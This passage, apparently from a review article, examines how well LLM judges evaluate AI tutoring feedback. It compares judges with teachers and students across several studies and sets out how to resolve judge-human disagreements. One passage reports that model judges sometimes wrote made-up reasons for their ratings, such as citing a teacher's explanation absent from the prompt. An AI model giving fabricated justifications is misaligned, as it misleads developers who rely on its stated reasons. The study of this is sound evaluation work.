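4. The fault fits a listed type, such as praising a wrong answer as correct or saturating the reply with praise.

A reply now counts as saturated with praise only if it has at least five praise phrases and they visibly displace educational content. The count is only supporting evidence, so the reply passes if the judge has to go through it sentence by sentence to reach five.

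This edit fixes a real fault in the rubric, but it also lowers the standard. A reply with four compliments and a weak hint would have failed before and would probably pass now. Some of the experts in *Howzat?* disliked excessive praise and would have marked it down. The new rubric suits an analyst looking for serious faults, but it would be a poor guide for a developer comparing the quality of two tutors.

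The results on the benchmark changed dramatically:

| | Original judges | Revised judges |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags upheld by reviewers | 24 | 43 |
| Share upheld | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Cases flagged at least once | 2,086 | 72 |

Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, but they believe the rubrics accounted for most of the reduction in flags. For three judges, they first changed only the number of runs. Requiring three failures instead of one cut the flags by about 40% on average. None of those judges had flagged more than 2% of cases, so if the runs had been independent, practically all the flags would have disappeared. Most of the false alarms were therefore probably systematic errors that the model repeated. Five of the final judges use only one run, including the readability judge, whose flags fell from 11.3% of cases to none.

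### The cost of unanimity

Requiring every run to fail a reply also discards real failures. If five independent runs each catch 90% of bad replies, all five agree on only 0.9⁵ = 59% of them. The loss grows quickly for failures that are harder to recognise:

| Each run catches | All three runs catch | All five runs catch |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |

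Runs of the same model tend to give the same verdicts, so the loss is smaller, but they also remove fewer false alarms than independent runs would.

An average detection rate can obscure which bad replies are missed. Suppose that half of the bad replies are blatant and every run catches them, while each run independently catches 80% of the others. A single run then catches 90% of all bad replies. A panel that requires all five runs to flag a reply still catches every blatant failure, but only 33% of the others, or 66% overall. A developer who tested the panel only on blatant failures would see a perfect score and miss this drop.

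To test for missed failures, MagicSchool's team wrote 570 replies with blatant, severe faults and required the revised judges to catch them. The team rejected one version of the student-safety judge because it passed a reply that answered an academic question but ignored the student's sign of distress. The final judges caught all 570. Some of the original judges had missed severe cases, including the maths judge, which caught only 73% of its set, so the team also made parts of some rubrics stricter.

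The way the team selected severe cases made them easier for the judges to catch. The team kept a case only if several LLM judges agreed with the human reviewers that it was a failure, and it dropped borderline ones. The test could therefore have excluded serious faults that models tend to overlook. Some judges were also tested on few cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

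Rejecting a response only when every judge objects is the wrong fix if the judges already miss too many bad responses. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges of AI feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Most of them accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. The best voting rule, which rejected feedback when at least 4 of the 14 judges objected, caught 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% for a majority vote.

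That rule still wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, roughly 36% of the rule's rejections would have been correct. A judge can miss most failures even when most of its flags are wrong. A developer who sees many false alarms therefore can't conclude that the judge is too strict about real faults, and also needs human ratings of some replies that passed. Those could include a random sample of replies that passed on the first run and MagicSchool's split verdicts, where requiring a unanimous verdict may have discarded real failures.

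### How far to trust the 48.9%

The improvement is too large to be an accident, but the 48.9% precision may not hold in live use. All 2,482 cases were synthetic, and the team chose requests likely to cause failures. If failures were ten times rarer in live traffic and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 9% of flags would be correct. The team also revised and tested the judges on the same cases, so the judges probably raise more false alarms on new ones.

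The two audits also checked flags differently. People checked all 88 later flags, but fixed rules dismissed many of the original 4,002 before anyone read them individually. Such rules can dismiss correct flags. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source documents, people reviewed 25 flags that counted as false alarms under the study's automatic labels. None was clearly a false alarm, and in 22 cases the judge had found a different error from the one the label covered.

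If 1% of the flags that MagicSchool's first audit rejected were actually correct, the original judges raised about 64 correct flags instead of 24. Their precision would still have been under 2%, but the number of real failures found would have fallen from about 64 to 43, instead of rising from 24 to 43 as the published figures show.

The later flags were also much more accurate on some criteria than others. The judges for malformed and truncated text raised 30 of the 88 flags, and all 30 were correct. Only 13 of the other 58 (22%) were correct. The judge for incomplete replies raised 20 of those 58. The main text describes these 20 as false alarms, but a table caption describes them as confirmed failures. The main text must be closer to the truth, because 20 more correct flags would bring the total to at least 50, and only 43 were correct.

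For criteria about teaching, the more important uncertainty is how many moderate failures the judges now miss. Nobody labelled the benchmark case by case, so Rohlfs and colleagues can't calculate a detection rate for it. The readability judge flags none of the 2,482 cases. Yet Rohlfs and O'Keefe (2026), in *How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool*, discuss an outside test in which only 66% of texts written for third-graders were at the right level, and only 35% of the science texts. They accept that the problem is real, but the test covered one of MagicSchool's weaker tools, and they have since changed its instructions. The benchmark also covers different material, so its rate of zero isn't necessarily wrong. Having teachers rate a random hundred of the replies for reading level would be a useful check before relying on that rate.

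Rohlfs and colleagues did not check the judges against teachers' ratings or break down errors by student group. They note that the readability and writing-style judges could affect students who are still learning English. They also say their unanimity rule would be unsuitable for a system that decides in real time what students may see.

### Scoring single turns or whole conversations

The number of false alarms and missed failures also depends on how much text the judge scores at once. A tutor may lead a pupil to the right answer over ten turns but give away a step in the third. A judge that returns one score for the whole conversation can easily miss this. Mussabayev and colleagues therefore had their judge check each turn, with the earlier conversation as context, against only the rules that applied at that point.

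In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (April 2026), Kobler, Clemson and colleagues at the University of Sydney compared turn-by-turn and whole-conversation scoring on real conversations. They wanted to know how students used AI tutors, which satisfaction ratings didn't reveal. One researcher labelled 248 conversations by hand, and a second independently labelled 100 of them. GPT-5 then scored the conversations both ways. For the turn-by-turn score, it classified each message or exchange, and a formula combined the results. For the whole-conversation score, it read the full conversation and assessed it in one step.

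| Quality | Correlation with people: by turn | Correlation with people: whole | Exact match with people: by turn | Exact match with people: whole | Exact match between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning orientation | 0.72 | 0.47 | 72% | 19% | 59% |
| Engagement in dialogue | 0.59 | 0.46 | 44% | 34% | 55% |
| Resistance to scaffolding | 0.67 | 0.49 | 63% | 47% | 60% |

Learning orientation is how much a student explores ideas instead of asking for answers. It often changes within a conversation. One student asked how the body converts glycerol into glucose and then requested practice exam questions. If each message is scored separately, the first counts as exploring and the second as seeking answers. A judge that scores both together has to weigh them against each other, and may not do so consistently.

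The advantage was clear for all three qualities, and GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern. Part of it may come from the prompts and formulas, which also differed between the methods. The comparison with people is less certain because Kobler and colleagues compared GPT-5's correlations with weighted kappas for the two human raters, and these measures aren't directly comparable. Exact matches are easier to compare, and GPT-5 did better on them than the second human rater for learning orientation but worse for engagement. Both raters also co-wrote the study, so their shared view of good learning may not be typical of teachers.

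Scoring each turn with GPT-5 cost $83 and took 30 hours, compared with $53 and 25 hours for whole conversations. Scoring by turn can also multiply false alarms if a single flagged turn is enough to flag a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable turns, about 10% of ten-turn conversations with no fault will contain at least one flag. The Sydney scores avoid this by combining all the turns, but one serious error can then have little effect on the average. A developer looking for serious errors should keep the turn-level flags and set the false-alarm rate according to conversation length.

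### Practice questions mistaken for homework

The models did worst on assignment dependency, which measures how much a student uses the tutor to complete assigned work. The models scored it only for whole conversations, and on a scale from 1 to 5 their average was 3.00, while the human average was 1.49. People gave the lowest rating, 1, to 198 of 245 conversations, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched them 81% of the time. GPT-5 matched them 38% of the time, and a simple program that searched for phrases such as "Question 1" matched them 82% of the time.

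Kobler and colleagues compare two figures that measure different things in an example from a medical sciences course. They write that automated methods flagged 72% of the course's conversations as assignment-related, while people identified only 7%, and they later describe this as a gap of 65 percentage points. In the study's results, the 72% is the course's average score, 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 7% is the share of conversations that people rated above 1. An average of 0.72 doesn't show how many conversations were flagged, because every conversation could have scored 0.72, or 72% could have scored 1 and the rest 0.

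A fairer comparison still leaves a large gap. If people rated 93% of the conversations 1 and the rest somewhere from 2 to 5, their average was between 1.07 and 1.28. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.72 for the model.

The course's AI tool gave students practice with past exam questions, so its conversations were likely to contain numbered questions and commands such as "calculate", which the judge's prompt listed as signs of copied homework. The prompt didn't include the tool's purpose. Adding a sentence about that purpose and rescoring the same conversations would show how many of these false alarms came from missing context.

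## Do students rate AI help as teachers and judges do?

Students' ratings of AI help agree only loosely with experts' ratings and, in published studies, are only weakly linked to LLM judges' labels. Students and experts do disagree about what helps, but some studies also had too few negative ratings to reveal any link that existed. Studies at Michigan and Tohoku compared students' ratings with teachers' ratings. A Berkeley study and one of Japanese biology pupils compared students with LLM judges, and a Sydney reanalysis compared students' satisfaction with measures that came mostly from a judge. None of the five had students, teachers and a judge rate the same large set of responses, so they can't show whether teachers would have predicted the students' ratings better than the judges did.

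### Students and experts on 139 programming hints

Phung and colleagues added a hint button to a four-week data science course in an online master's degree at the University of Michigan. When a student pressed it, the system ran the student's program, had GPT-4 write a corrected version and an explanation of the bugs, and showed only a short hint about one bug. Of the 74 students, 34 asked for hints, and they rated 139 of their 158 hints as helpful or unhelpful. After the course, two experienced Python teachers discussed each hint and approved it only if it met all four criteria in their rubric.

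| | Experts approve | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student finds it helpful | 68 | 11 | 79 |
| Student finds it unhelpful | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| Total | 105 | 34 | 139 |

Students and experts agreed on 91 hints, or 65.5%. Chance alone would produce 53.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.26. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.43, and the real uncertainty is larger because all the ratings came from the same 34 students.

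Some of the disagreement arose because the experts approved 26 more hints than the students did, which made at least 26 disagreements inevitable and capped kappa at 0.60. The experts' verdicts were still informative, since students found 65% of the approved hints helpful but only 32% of the rejected ones. Filtering the hints with the experts' rubric would have raised the share that students found helpful from 57% to 65%, but it would also have removed 11 hints that had helped someone. Most of those 11 were partly wrong, and Phung and colleagues suggest that the students used the correct part to fix their bugs.

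It is unclear how high kappa could have gone with better hints or a better rubric. The experts reached each verdict together, so the study doesn't show how closely they would have agreed if they had judged separately. Two students' ratings of the same hint can't be compared either, because each hint was for one student's program.

### Why students rejected hints that experts approved

In one case, students had to load every Excel file in a folder, remove irrelevant rows from each sheet and combine the results. One student's program opened one sheet of one file. Before requesting a hint, the student typed that the current issue was how to merge the sheets, given that one file had only a single sheet. The hint was a question about whether the file path pointed to the files. The experts approved it because their rubric covered only problems in the program.

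The system had stored this comment without passing it to GPT-4. When the researchers added it to the prompt, the new hint was a question about how the program should handle a one-sheet file and whether the rules for first and last sheets should both apply to it.

This was one of the eight approved hints that missed the student's main concern. In four other mismatches, a later hint added nothing to an earlier one on the same question. Two hints addressed a small bug when the student had barely started or was taking the wrong approach, and two only pointed out that the code was incomplete when the student was making good progress. The rest were the ten cases in which the student seemed to want more detail and 11 that the researchers could not explain.

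An LLM judge with the same rubric would probably make many of the same mistakes. Twelve of the mismatches depended on information outside the current program, either the student's main concern or the earlier hints. To catch these mismatches, a judge would need that information in its prompt and a rubric criterion that requires using it.

Phung and colleagues added four criteria to the rubric, including whether a hint addresses the student's main concern and whether it adds to earlier hints. Using the longer rubric, the experts rejected all 16 hints known to have such faults. If their other ratings stayed the same, their agreement with students would rise from 65.5% to 77%. However, the researchers had derived the new criteria from those 16 hints, so this was not an independent test. They also didn't have the experts use the longer rubric to re-rate the 68 hints that students and experts had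 both approved. If the experts rejected 16 of those, agreement would fall back to 65.5%.

The revised prompts' hints met the longer rubric in all 16 cases, but they still need a similar test because no student rated them. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) describes a classroom trial in which GPT-4 hints also missed some students' main concerns. For a second run, the researchers added students' written reflections to the prompt, but they also changed its language and format, so comparing the two runs can't isolate the effect of the reflections.

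### What 45 dislikes can show

Coyne and colleagues studied far more feedback, but students rated a far smaller share of it. Their data came from a compulsory online English course in which 1,899 students submitted 20,255 drafts. Three systems commented on language errors, and all three used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to correct the draft. One then produced its comments by filling in fixed templates, while the other two had GPT-4o write them.

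Students could like or dislike any comment. Half of the students never opened the feedback tab, and the others viewed 19,470 comments and reacted to about 3% of them. The paper reports 597 reactions, but its breakdown by system adds up to 588, of which 543 (92%) were likes and 45 were dislikes. Only 259 students reacted, and ten heavy users probably gave about a third of the reactions.

Four English teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, rated 581 comments, including 295 that students had viewed or reacted to. The teachers' average rating for overall quality was 4.12 for comments students liked, 4.04 for comments they viewed without reacting, and 3.83 for comments they disliked. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.0625), and Coyne and colleagues conclude that teacher and student ratings measure fundamentally different things.

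The data are too sparse for that conclusion. Suppose teachers' ratings have a standard deviation of one point, and the teachers rated all 45 disliked comments and 150 liked ones. If teachers in general rate disliked comments 0.29 points lower, a study of this size would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.04 to 0.62, which is compatible with either no relation or a substantial one. To detect a gap of 0.29 points 80% of the time with the same mix of reactions, teachers would have to rate about 100 disliked comments and 1,200 liked ones.

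Unreliable ratings make a relation even harder to find, and the teachers' agreement with one another on overall quality was modest (alpha = 0.45).

Teachers and students both rated the template system lowest, which is weak evidence that they agree. Among the comments that students had viewed or reacted to, teachers gave the template system an average of 3.46 and the other two 4.45 and 4.57. Students disliked 10% of the template comments they reacted to, compared with 5.8% for the other two systems combined, but this difference could be chance (*p* is about 0.06 even if every reaction is independent).

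The two gaps also differ greatly in size. Teachers found that only 41% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with at least 98% for the other systems. Yet 90% of students' reactions to the template comments were likes. Some students may have needed only a pointer to the error, while others who found the comments inadequate may have left without reacting.

In 20 of the 22 written reports explaining a dislike, students said the comment was factually wrong. The other two concerned the highlighted text. Such reports can reveal only errors that students notice. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), programming students struggled to tell whether feedback from GPT-4 Turbo was correct unless the feedback and the code were simple. Many of those who succeeded had run the code. A like from a student who hasn't tested the advice is therefore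 weak evidence that it is accurate.

Mostly positive ratings are common elsewhere too. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), students gave 80% of 194 conversations with language models a 4 or 5 out of 5, and only about 12 conversations a 1 or 2. Those low ratings are too few to test whether a judge can detect what students dislike.

### Berkeley's 3,869 student ratings

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared student ratings with a judge's labels on a much larger scale, using 10,235 submissions to an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. After each failed submission, the student received feedback from one of two GPT-4 tutors. The baseline tutor served students in autumn 2024. Its successor, used in autumn 2025, first identified likely misconceptions from a list written by instructors.

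The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 labelled every feedback message on MRBench's eight dimensions, such as whether it identifies the mistake and provides guidance. Students had rated 3,869 of the messages on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Helpful, everything fixed |
| 4 | Helpful, not everything fixed |
| 3 | Not helpful, but made sense |
| 2 | Not helpful and did not make sense |
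| 1 | Misleading or wrong |

The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as helpful and used logistic regression to see which labels predicted it. This method estimates an odds ratio for each predictor, where 1 means no relation. For example, if 60% of messages without a certain quality are helpful, their odds of being helpful are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the odds ratio for that quality is also 1.5, the odds for messages with it are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so 69% of them would be helpful.

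One model used only the judge's pedagogical labels, another used only measures of whether students acted on the feedback, and a third used both. All three also included which tutor wrote the message. The table shows the published coefficients as odds ratios, and asterisks mark those the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Predictor | Pedagogy only | Use of feedback only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
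| Identifies the mistake | 0.86 | | 0.59* |
| Locates the mistake | 1.14 | | 1.30 |
| Doesn't reveal the answer | 0.82 | | 0.81 |
| Provides guidance | 1.56* | | 1.42* |
| Makes the next step clear | 0.84 | | 0.91 |
| Is coherent | 0.83 | | 0.90 |
| Sounds human | 2.98 | | 3.53 |
| Share of feedback the student used | | 1.52* | 1.54* |
| Share of used feedback applied correctly | | 1.21* | 1.19* |
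| Pseudo R² | 0.0048 | 0.0047 | 0.0064 |

Except for guidance, the pedagogical labels predicted helpfulness weakly or not at all. Identifying the mistake was linked to lower ratings in the combined model, and Niousha and colleagues suggest that students find feedback less helpful if it only points out an error. The two measures of use were steadier predictors, as their odds ratios barely changed when the researchers added the pedagogical labels.

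Even so, none of the models predicted students' ratings well. All three had a pseudo R² below 0.01, which measures how much better a model fits than one that gives every message the same probability of being helpful. If 60% of messages were helpful, a pseudo R² of 0.0048 would correspond to splitting them into two equal groups, one with 56% helpful messages and the other with 64%. Some of this small improvement came from knowing which tutor wrote the message.

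Niousha and colleagues conclude that students' ratings are more strongly associated with their use of feedback than with its pedagogical quality. The model fits don't support a large difference, since the pedagogy-only model scored 0.0048 and the use-only model scored 0.0047. The use-only model does have the advantage of using two measures instead of seven.

The published standard errors also look too small. The paper reports a standard error of about 0.05 for the difference between tutors. With 954 ratings of one tutor and 2,915 of the other, ordinary logistic regression on independent ratings can't give one below about 0.075. If the other standard errors are too small by the same proportion, the links with guidance and use are much less certain than they appear. Students gave about four ratings each, so the ratings weren't fully independent.

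The weak results may be due as much to the labels as to students' preferences. On several dimensions, the judge gave nearly every message the desired label, and a label that hardly varies can't predict much, however important the quality is to students. For example, the judge labelled over 99% of messages as sounding human, so the large odds ratio for that quality is based on very few exceptions. It approved the tone of every message, so tone isn't in the models.

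The researchers checked GPT-4.1's labels on only 20 interactions. Its average kappa across the pedagogical dimensions was 0.65 with one human annotator and 0.44 with the other, while the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.76. At the published rates, only about two of the 20 messages would have lacked adequate guidance, so the check is weak evidence of whether GPT-4.1 can recognise poor guidance. Random errors in its labels would also weaken their relation to student ratings. A larger sample labelled by teachers could show whether human labels of pedagogical quality predict helpfulness better than GPT-4.1's do.

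### Whether students used the feedback

To measure use, Niousha and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the student's code from before and after the feedback. The model labeled whether each sentence of the feedback had influenced the next edit and, if so, whether the student had applied the suggestion correctly. If a message has four sentences and the student acts on three but applies only two correctly, the score is 75% for use and 67% for success.

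In the same check of 20 interactions, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and the two human raters was 0.67 to 0.76 for use and 0.80 to 1.00 for success. The kappa between the two raters was 0.89 for use and 0.80 for success. These labels seem more reliable than the pedagogical ones, which may be one reason they were steadier predictors.

The two tutors differed more in how often students used their feedback than in some of the pedagogical labels. About 89% of the baseline tutor's messages and 90% of the newer tutor's provided adequate guidance. But depending on the assignment, students used 64% to 74% of the baseline tutor's feedback and 81% to 86% of the newer tutor's. Students in the later semester may have differed in other ways, so the newer tutor may not have caused the whole increase.

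A change in the code doesn't prove that the student followed the feedback. The course's automatic grader also showed students which tests they had failed. A student could have fixed the problem without reading the tutor's message, and the edit given to the judge would still have matched the advice.

A tutor can also score higher on success by giving too much help. When the baseline tutor revealed an answer, the average success score was 68%, compared with 51% when it didn't. For the newer tutor, the scores were 79% and 53%. Niousha and colleagues think students were copying the answers, so a developer who optimised for success alone could end up with a tutor that solves the problem for the student.

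Student ratings are related to success partly because the rating scale itself refers to success. The top rating means that everything was fixed, and the next one means that some problems remained. Counting both as "helpful" removes some of the overlap, but the scale still encourages students to think about whether their code worked. Asking students only whether the feedback helped would give a cleaner comparison.

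When questions have definite answers, a developer can check the student's next attempt without a judge. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues did this with 321 Japanese pupils aged 15 to 16 in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026). GPT-5 wrote six types of feedback on multiple-choice biology questions, and the researchers randomly chose which type each pupil received for each question. They excluded messages that gave the answer away. Among pupils whose first answer was wrong, 47% to 64% corrected it on the next attempt, depending on the type of feedback.

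Pupils also rated the feedback on six criteria, including trustworthiness and ease of understanding. They rated feedback with advanced material beyond the question significantly lower than the standard feedback on five of the six criteria, and those who received it were less likely to correct their answers. Feedback with concrete revision steps also led to fewer corrections, but its ratings were similar to the standard version's. A developer who relied only on the ratings would have missed that difference. Correcting the next answer doesn't show what pupils remembered later.

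### Can a judge predict pupils' ratings?

*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* used the same biology ratings to test six models directly against pupils. Each model rated all 222 feedback messages on the same six criteria and three-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 36 combinations of feedback type and criterion, then compared the models' averages with the pupils'. They also ran the test with personality profiles of pupils added to the prompt.

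| Model | Rank correlation | Average error in points | Rank correlation with personality profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Without profiles, GPT-5 had the highest correlation with pupils' ratings, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.37 to 0.81, because there were only 36 averages. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL 8B, had the lowest average error but almost no correlation with pupils' ratings. It tended to rate feedback near the middle of the scale, which kept its errors small but did not identify the feedback pupils preferred.

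Even GPT-5's correlation may overstate how well it predicts pupils' preferences between types of feedback. The 36 averages differ by criterion as well as by type. If pupils generally rate trustworthiness higher than new knowledge, a model could get much of the order right by predicting that difference alone. To choose between types of feedback, a developer would need the correlation within each criterion.

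The personality profiles raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.53 to 0.10. A developer therefore can't assume that telling a judge more about users will bring its ratings closer to the users' own.

The models did much worse at predicting individual ratings. Without examples of a pupil's earlier ratings, many of the correlations between their predictions and individual pupils' ratings were only about 0.1. Every model improved when given six examples of the same pupil's ratings on other questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.48 when it also had the pupil's personality profile. Some of that gain may come from learning how generously a pupil rates, rather than what kind of feedback helps that pupil.

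The reasons the models wrote for their ratings were sometimes made up. For example, a model's reason might be that the feedback was consistent with the teacher's explanation, although the prompt contained no such explanation. A developer who asks a model to rate as a pupil would therefore not get a pupil's reasons, even when the model's score matches a pupil's.

### Satisfaction with whole conversations

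Kobler and colleagues tested whether their four measures of how students use AI tutors were related to students' satisfaction. They used 100 conversations from RECIPE4U, a public set of dialogues between ChatGPT and students in Korean university writing courses. Students had rated individual ChatGPT responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these ratings for each conversation. GPT-4.1-mini scored the conversations on three of the measures, and a rule-based program scored them on the fourth.

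| Measure | Correlation with satisfaction | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement in dialogue | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Learning orientation | −0.02 | 0.82 |
| Resistance to scaffolding | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Assignment dependency | −0.03 | 0.78 |

None of the correlations was significant. Kobler and colleagues say this confirms a disconnect between satisfaction and teaching goals. These results make a strong linear relation unlikely, but a study of 100 conversations would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time.

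Errors by the judge could also hide a relation. In the researchers' own data, GPT-4.1-mini's engagement scores correlated at only 0.42 with human ratings. If the judge was equally accurate here and its errors were unrelated to satisfaction, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.08, the same as the published figure. The assignment measure had a different problem, because nearly all its scores were close to zero in these writing courses.

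A correlation can also miss a relation that rises and then falls. Conversations with a satisfaction rating of 4 had an average learning orientation of 0.57, compared with 0.28 for those rated 5. This could mean the most satisfied students were more often looking for quick answers, but Kobler and colleagues caution that individual rating levels had few conversations.

The four measures describe what students did, such as asking exploratory questions or ignoring a hint, not how good the tutor's replies were. A student can ask thoughtful questions and still receive poor answers. The reanalysis therefore can't show whether students and a judge would agree about the quality of the same reply.

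## When a judge and a person disagree, who is right?

In the earlier example of 200 algebra replies, the judge and the teacher disagreed on 40. The judge may be wrong about some of these, the teacher may have misread others, and on others both verdicts may be reasonable. The developer needs to tell these cases apart because each needs a different fix. A developer who treats the teacher's verdicts as the truth would count all 40 as the judge's mistakes.

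### Four kinds of disagreement

These invented examples all concern replies to the pupil who expanded 2(x + 3) = 14 as 2x + 3 = 14.

| Kind | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | The tutor suggests dividing both sides by 2 first. The judge rejects this as invalid, but the step is correct and the teacher accepts it. | Change the judge's model or prompt |
| Human error | The teacher rejects a reply for revealing that x = 4. She overlooked that the pupil had already found the answer and the tutor was only confirming it. | Correct the rating |
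| Unclear rubric | The rubric forbids "giving the answer". The tutor writes 2x + 6 = 14. The judge accepts the reply because it doesn't state x = 4. The teacher rejects it because it corrects the line for the pupil. | Reword the criterion |
| Different teaching philosophy | The rubric now says that a tutor may correct one line, so the judge accepts the same reply. The teacher still rejects it, because she thinks pupils should find their own mistakes. | Decide which approach the tool should follow |

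Rewording a criterion can settle what it means, but not whether it describes good teaching. In the last example, the teacher disagrees with whoever wrote the rubric rather than with the judge.

Some mismatches occur even when raters agree about the reply. Thomas and colleagues show part of a tutoring transcript in which a student answers 17u instead of −17u. Two coders marked where errors occurred. Both marked the software's error message, but one also marked the student's answer two seconds earlier, while the other also marked the tutor's "Not quite" three seconds later. They had noticed the same mistake, but comparing their marks line by line produces two disagreements. A developer who scores tutoring turn by turn should check for mismatches like these before deciding who is right.

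### How a blind third review works

Another teacher can help to tell judge errors from human errors, provided she doesn't know whose verdict is whose. For the 40 disputed replies, the review could work like this:

1. The reviewer rates each reply herself before seeing either verdict.
2. She then reads both verdicts and the reasons for them, in random order. Someone has first rewritten each reason as one plain sentence, because length and style could reveal which came from the judge.
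3. She marks each verdict as sound, mistaken or defensible, and points to the words in the conversation that decide it.
4. If she finds both verdicts defensible, the developer rewords the criterion and has the teacher and the judge rate the reply again.

The third step depends largely on the reasons given. "Dividing first is not allowed" is false, so the judge made an error. "It corrects her line for her" is true, so we need to check whether the rubric forbids it. The fourth step shows whether the disagreement comes from an unclear rubric or a difference in teaching philosophy. If the teacher now accepts the reply without reservation, the rubric's wording was the problem. If she says that the reply meets the criterion but is still poor teaching, the disagreement is about philosophy.

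Sometimes raters' reasons confirm that a disagreement is real. At Tohoku, raters who reviewed their conflicting ratings each defended their own, which Coyne and colleagues take as a sign that some of the low agreement came from pedagogical differences.

However, a judge's written reason can be a poor guide to its score. Thomas and colleagues recommend checking whether a person can predict the judge's verdict from its explanation alone. If a reviewer who sees only the reasons gets half of the accept-or-reject verdicts wrong, those reasons can't be used to sort the disagreements. The reviewer should also rate some replies that the judge and the teacher agreed on, since both may have made the same mistake.

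### The case against treating human ratings as truth

Thomas and colleagues argue that researchers should use agreement between raters to locate problems, not as a pass mark. Suppose two teachers reach a kappa of 0.45 on whether hints are good scaffolding. Researchers who treat 0.80 as a pass mark might have the teachers discuss their ratings until they reach it, which can force a consensus and remove real differences of opinion from the data. Looking at where the teachers differed is more useful. If nearly all the disputed hints show the pupil one completed step, the researchers need to clarify in their definition of scaffolding whether that is acceptable.

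Some ratings are still useful when agreement is low. When teachers with different views of teaching agree about a hint, it is probably a clear example of good or bad scaffolding, so it would be a good candidate to include in the judge's prompt.

High agreement can mislead, because raters can share a mistake. If a rubric defines engagement as raising a hand, two observers may agree almost perfectly and both miss every pupil who is quietly following the lesson. An LLM judge that learned the same definition would agree with them and miss the same pupils.

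Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, put human coders through the same blind review as the models. Three trained coders and five models used a list of 72 codes to label what teachers had asked an AI platform for in 2,560 messages, with any number of codes per message. They did not rate AI output. The researchers measured overlap between two sources as the number of codes both assigned divided by the number either assigned. The average overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so the models did worse by the usual standard.

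An education researcher with school teaching experience then compared pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who or what had produced them. The reviewer had a preference in 515 human–model pairs, choosing the human coding in 265 (51.5%) and the model coding in 250 (48.5%). The 95% interval for the human share is 47% to 56%.

| Model | Overlap with human coders | Reviewer preferred the model |
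|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The even split averages models of very different quality. The reviewer preferred the first three models in 55% of their pairs and the other two in 39%. The first three also overlapped more with the human coders, so agreement separated the stronger models from the weaker ones, but it was misleading as a measure of how the models compared with people.

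The results for individual codes show errors by both people and models. The human coders agreed fairly well on which messages concerned English language arts skills. But when only a model had applied that code, the reviewer endorsed it 61% of the time, compared with 30% when only a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders all tended to apply the code too narrowly. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the reviewer endorsed 86% of the disputed human uses and only 27% of the models'. Applying that code often requires inferring what a teacher intends. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs, so these percentages are rough.

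The study had only one reviewer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have agreed more with the human coders. An even split shows only that this reviewer found the two sources about equally good, and both could have been wrong about the same messages.

### Why human error doesn't validate the judge

If teachers' ratings contain mistakes, a judge that disagrees with them may be right, but it may also be wrong more often than they are. The agreement figure alone can't distinguish these cases. Suppose every reply has one correct verdict, either accept or reject, and that the judge and the teacher make independent errors:

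| | Equally accurate | Teacher more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher is right | 85% | 95% |
| Judge is right | 85% | 77.2% |
| They agree | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Judge is right when they disagree | 50% | 15% |

To find out which column applies, someone has to examine the disagreements. In Liu's study a person did this, so the finding that some models matched the human coders rests on human judgement. We can't dismiss human judgement as too unreliable to test an LLM judge and then use it to show that the judge is reliable. The sensible response to rater error is therefore to improve the human evidence by using more raters, recording their reasons and having someone review disputes blind.

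### When more than one rating is defensible

A third reviewer may find both verdicts on a reply reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to test a judge when this is common. It separates three reasons people rate the same item differently. Raters may interpret the item differently, some may make mistakes, and the form may force them to choose one answer when they consider several reasonable.

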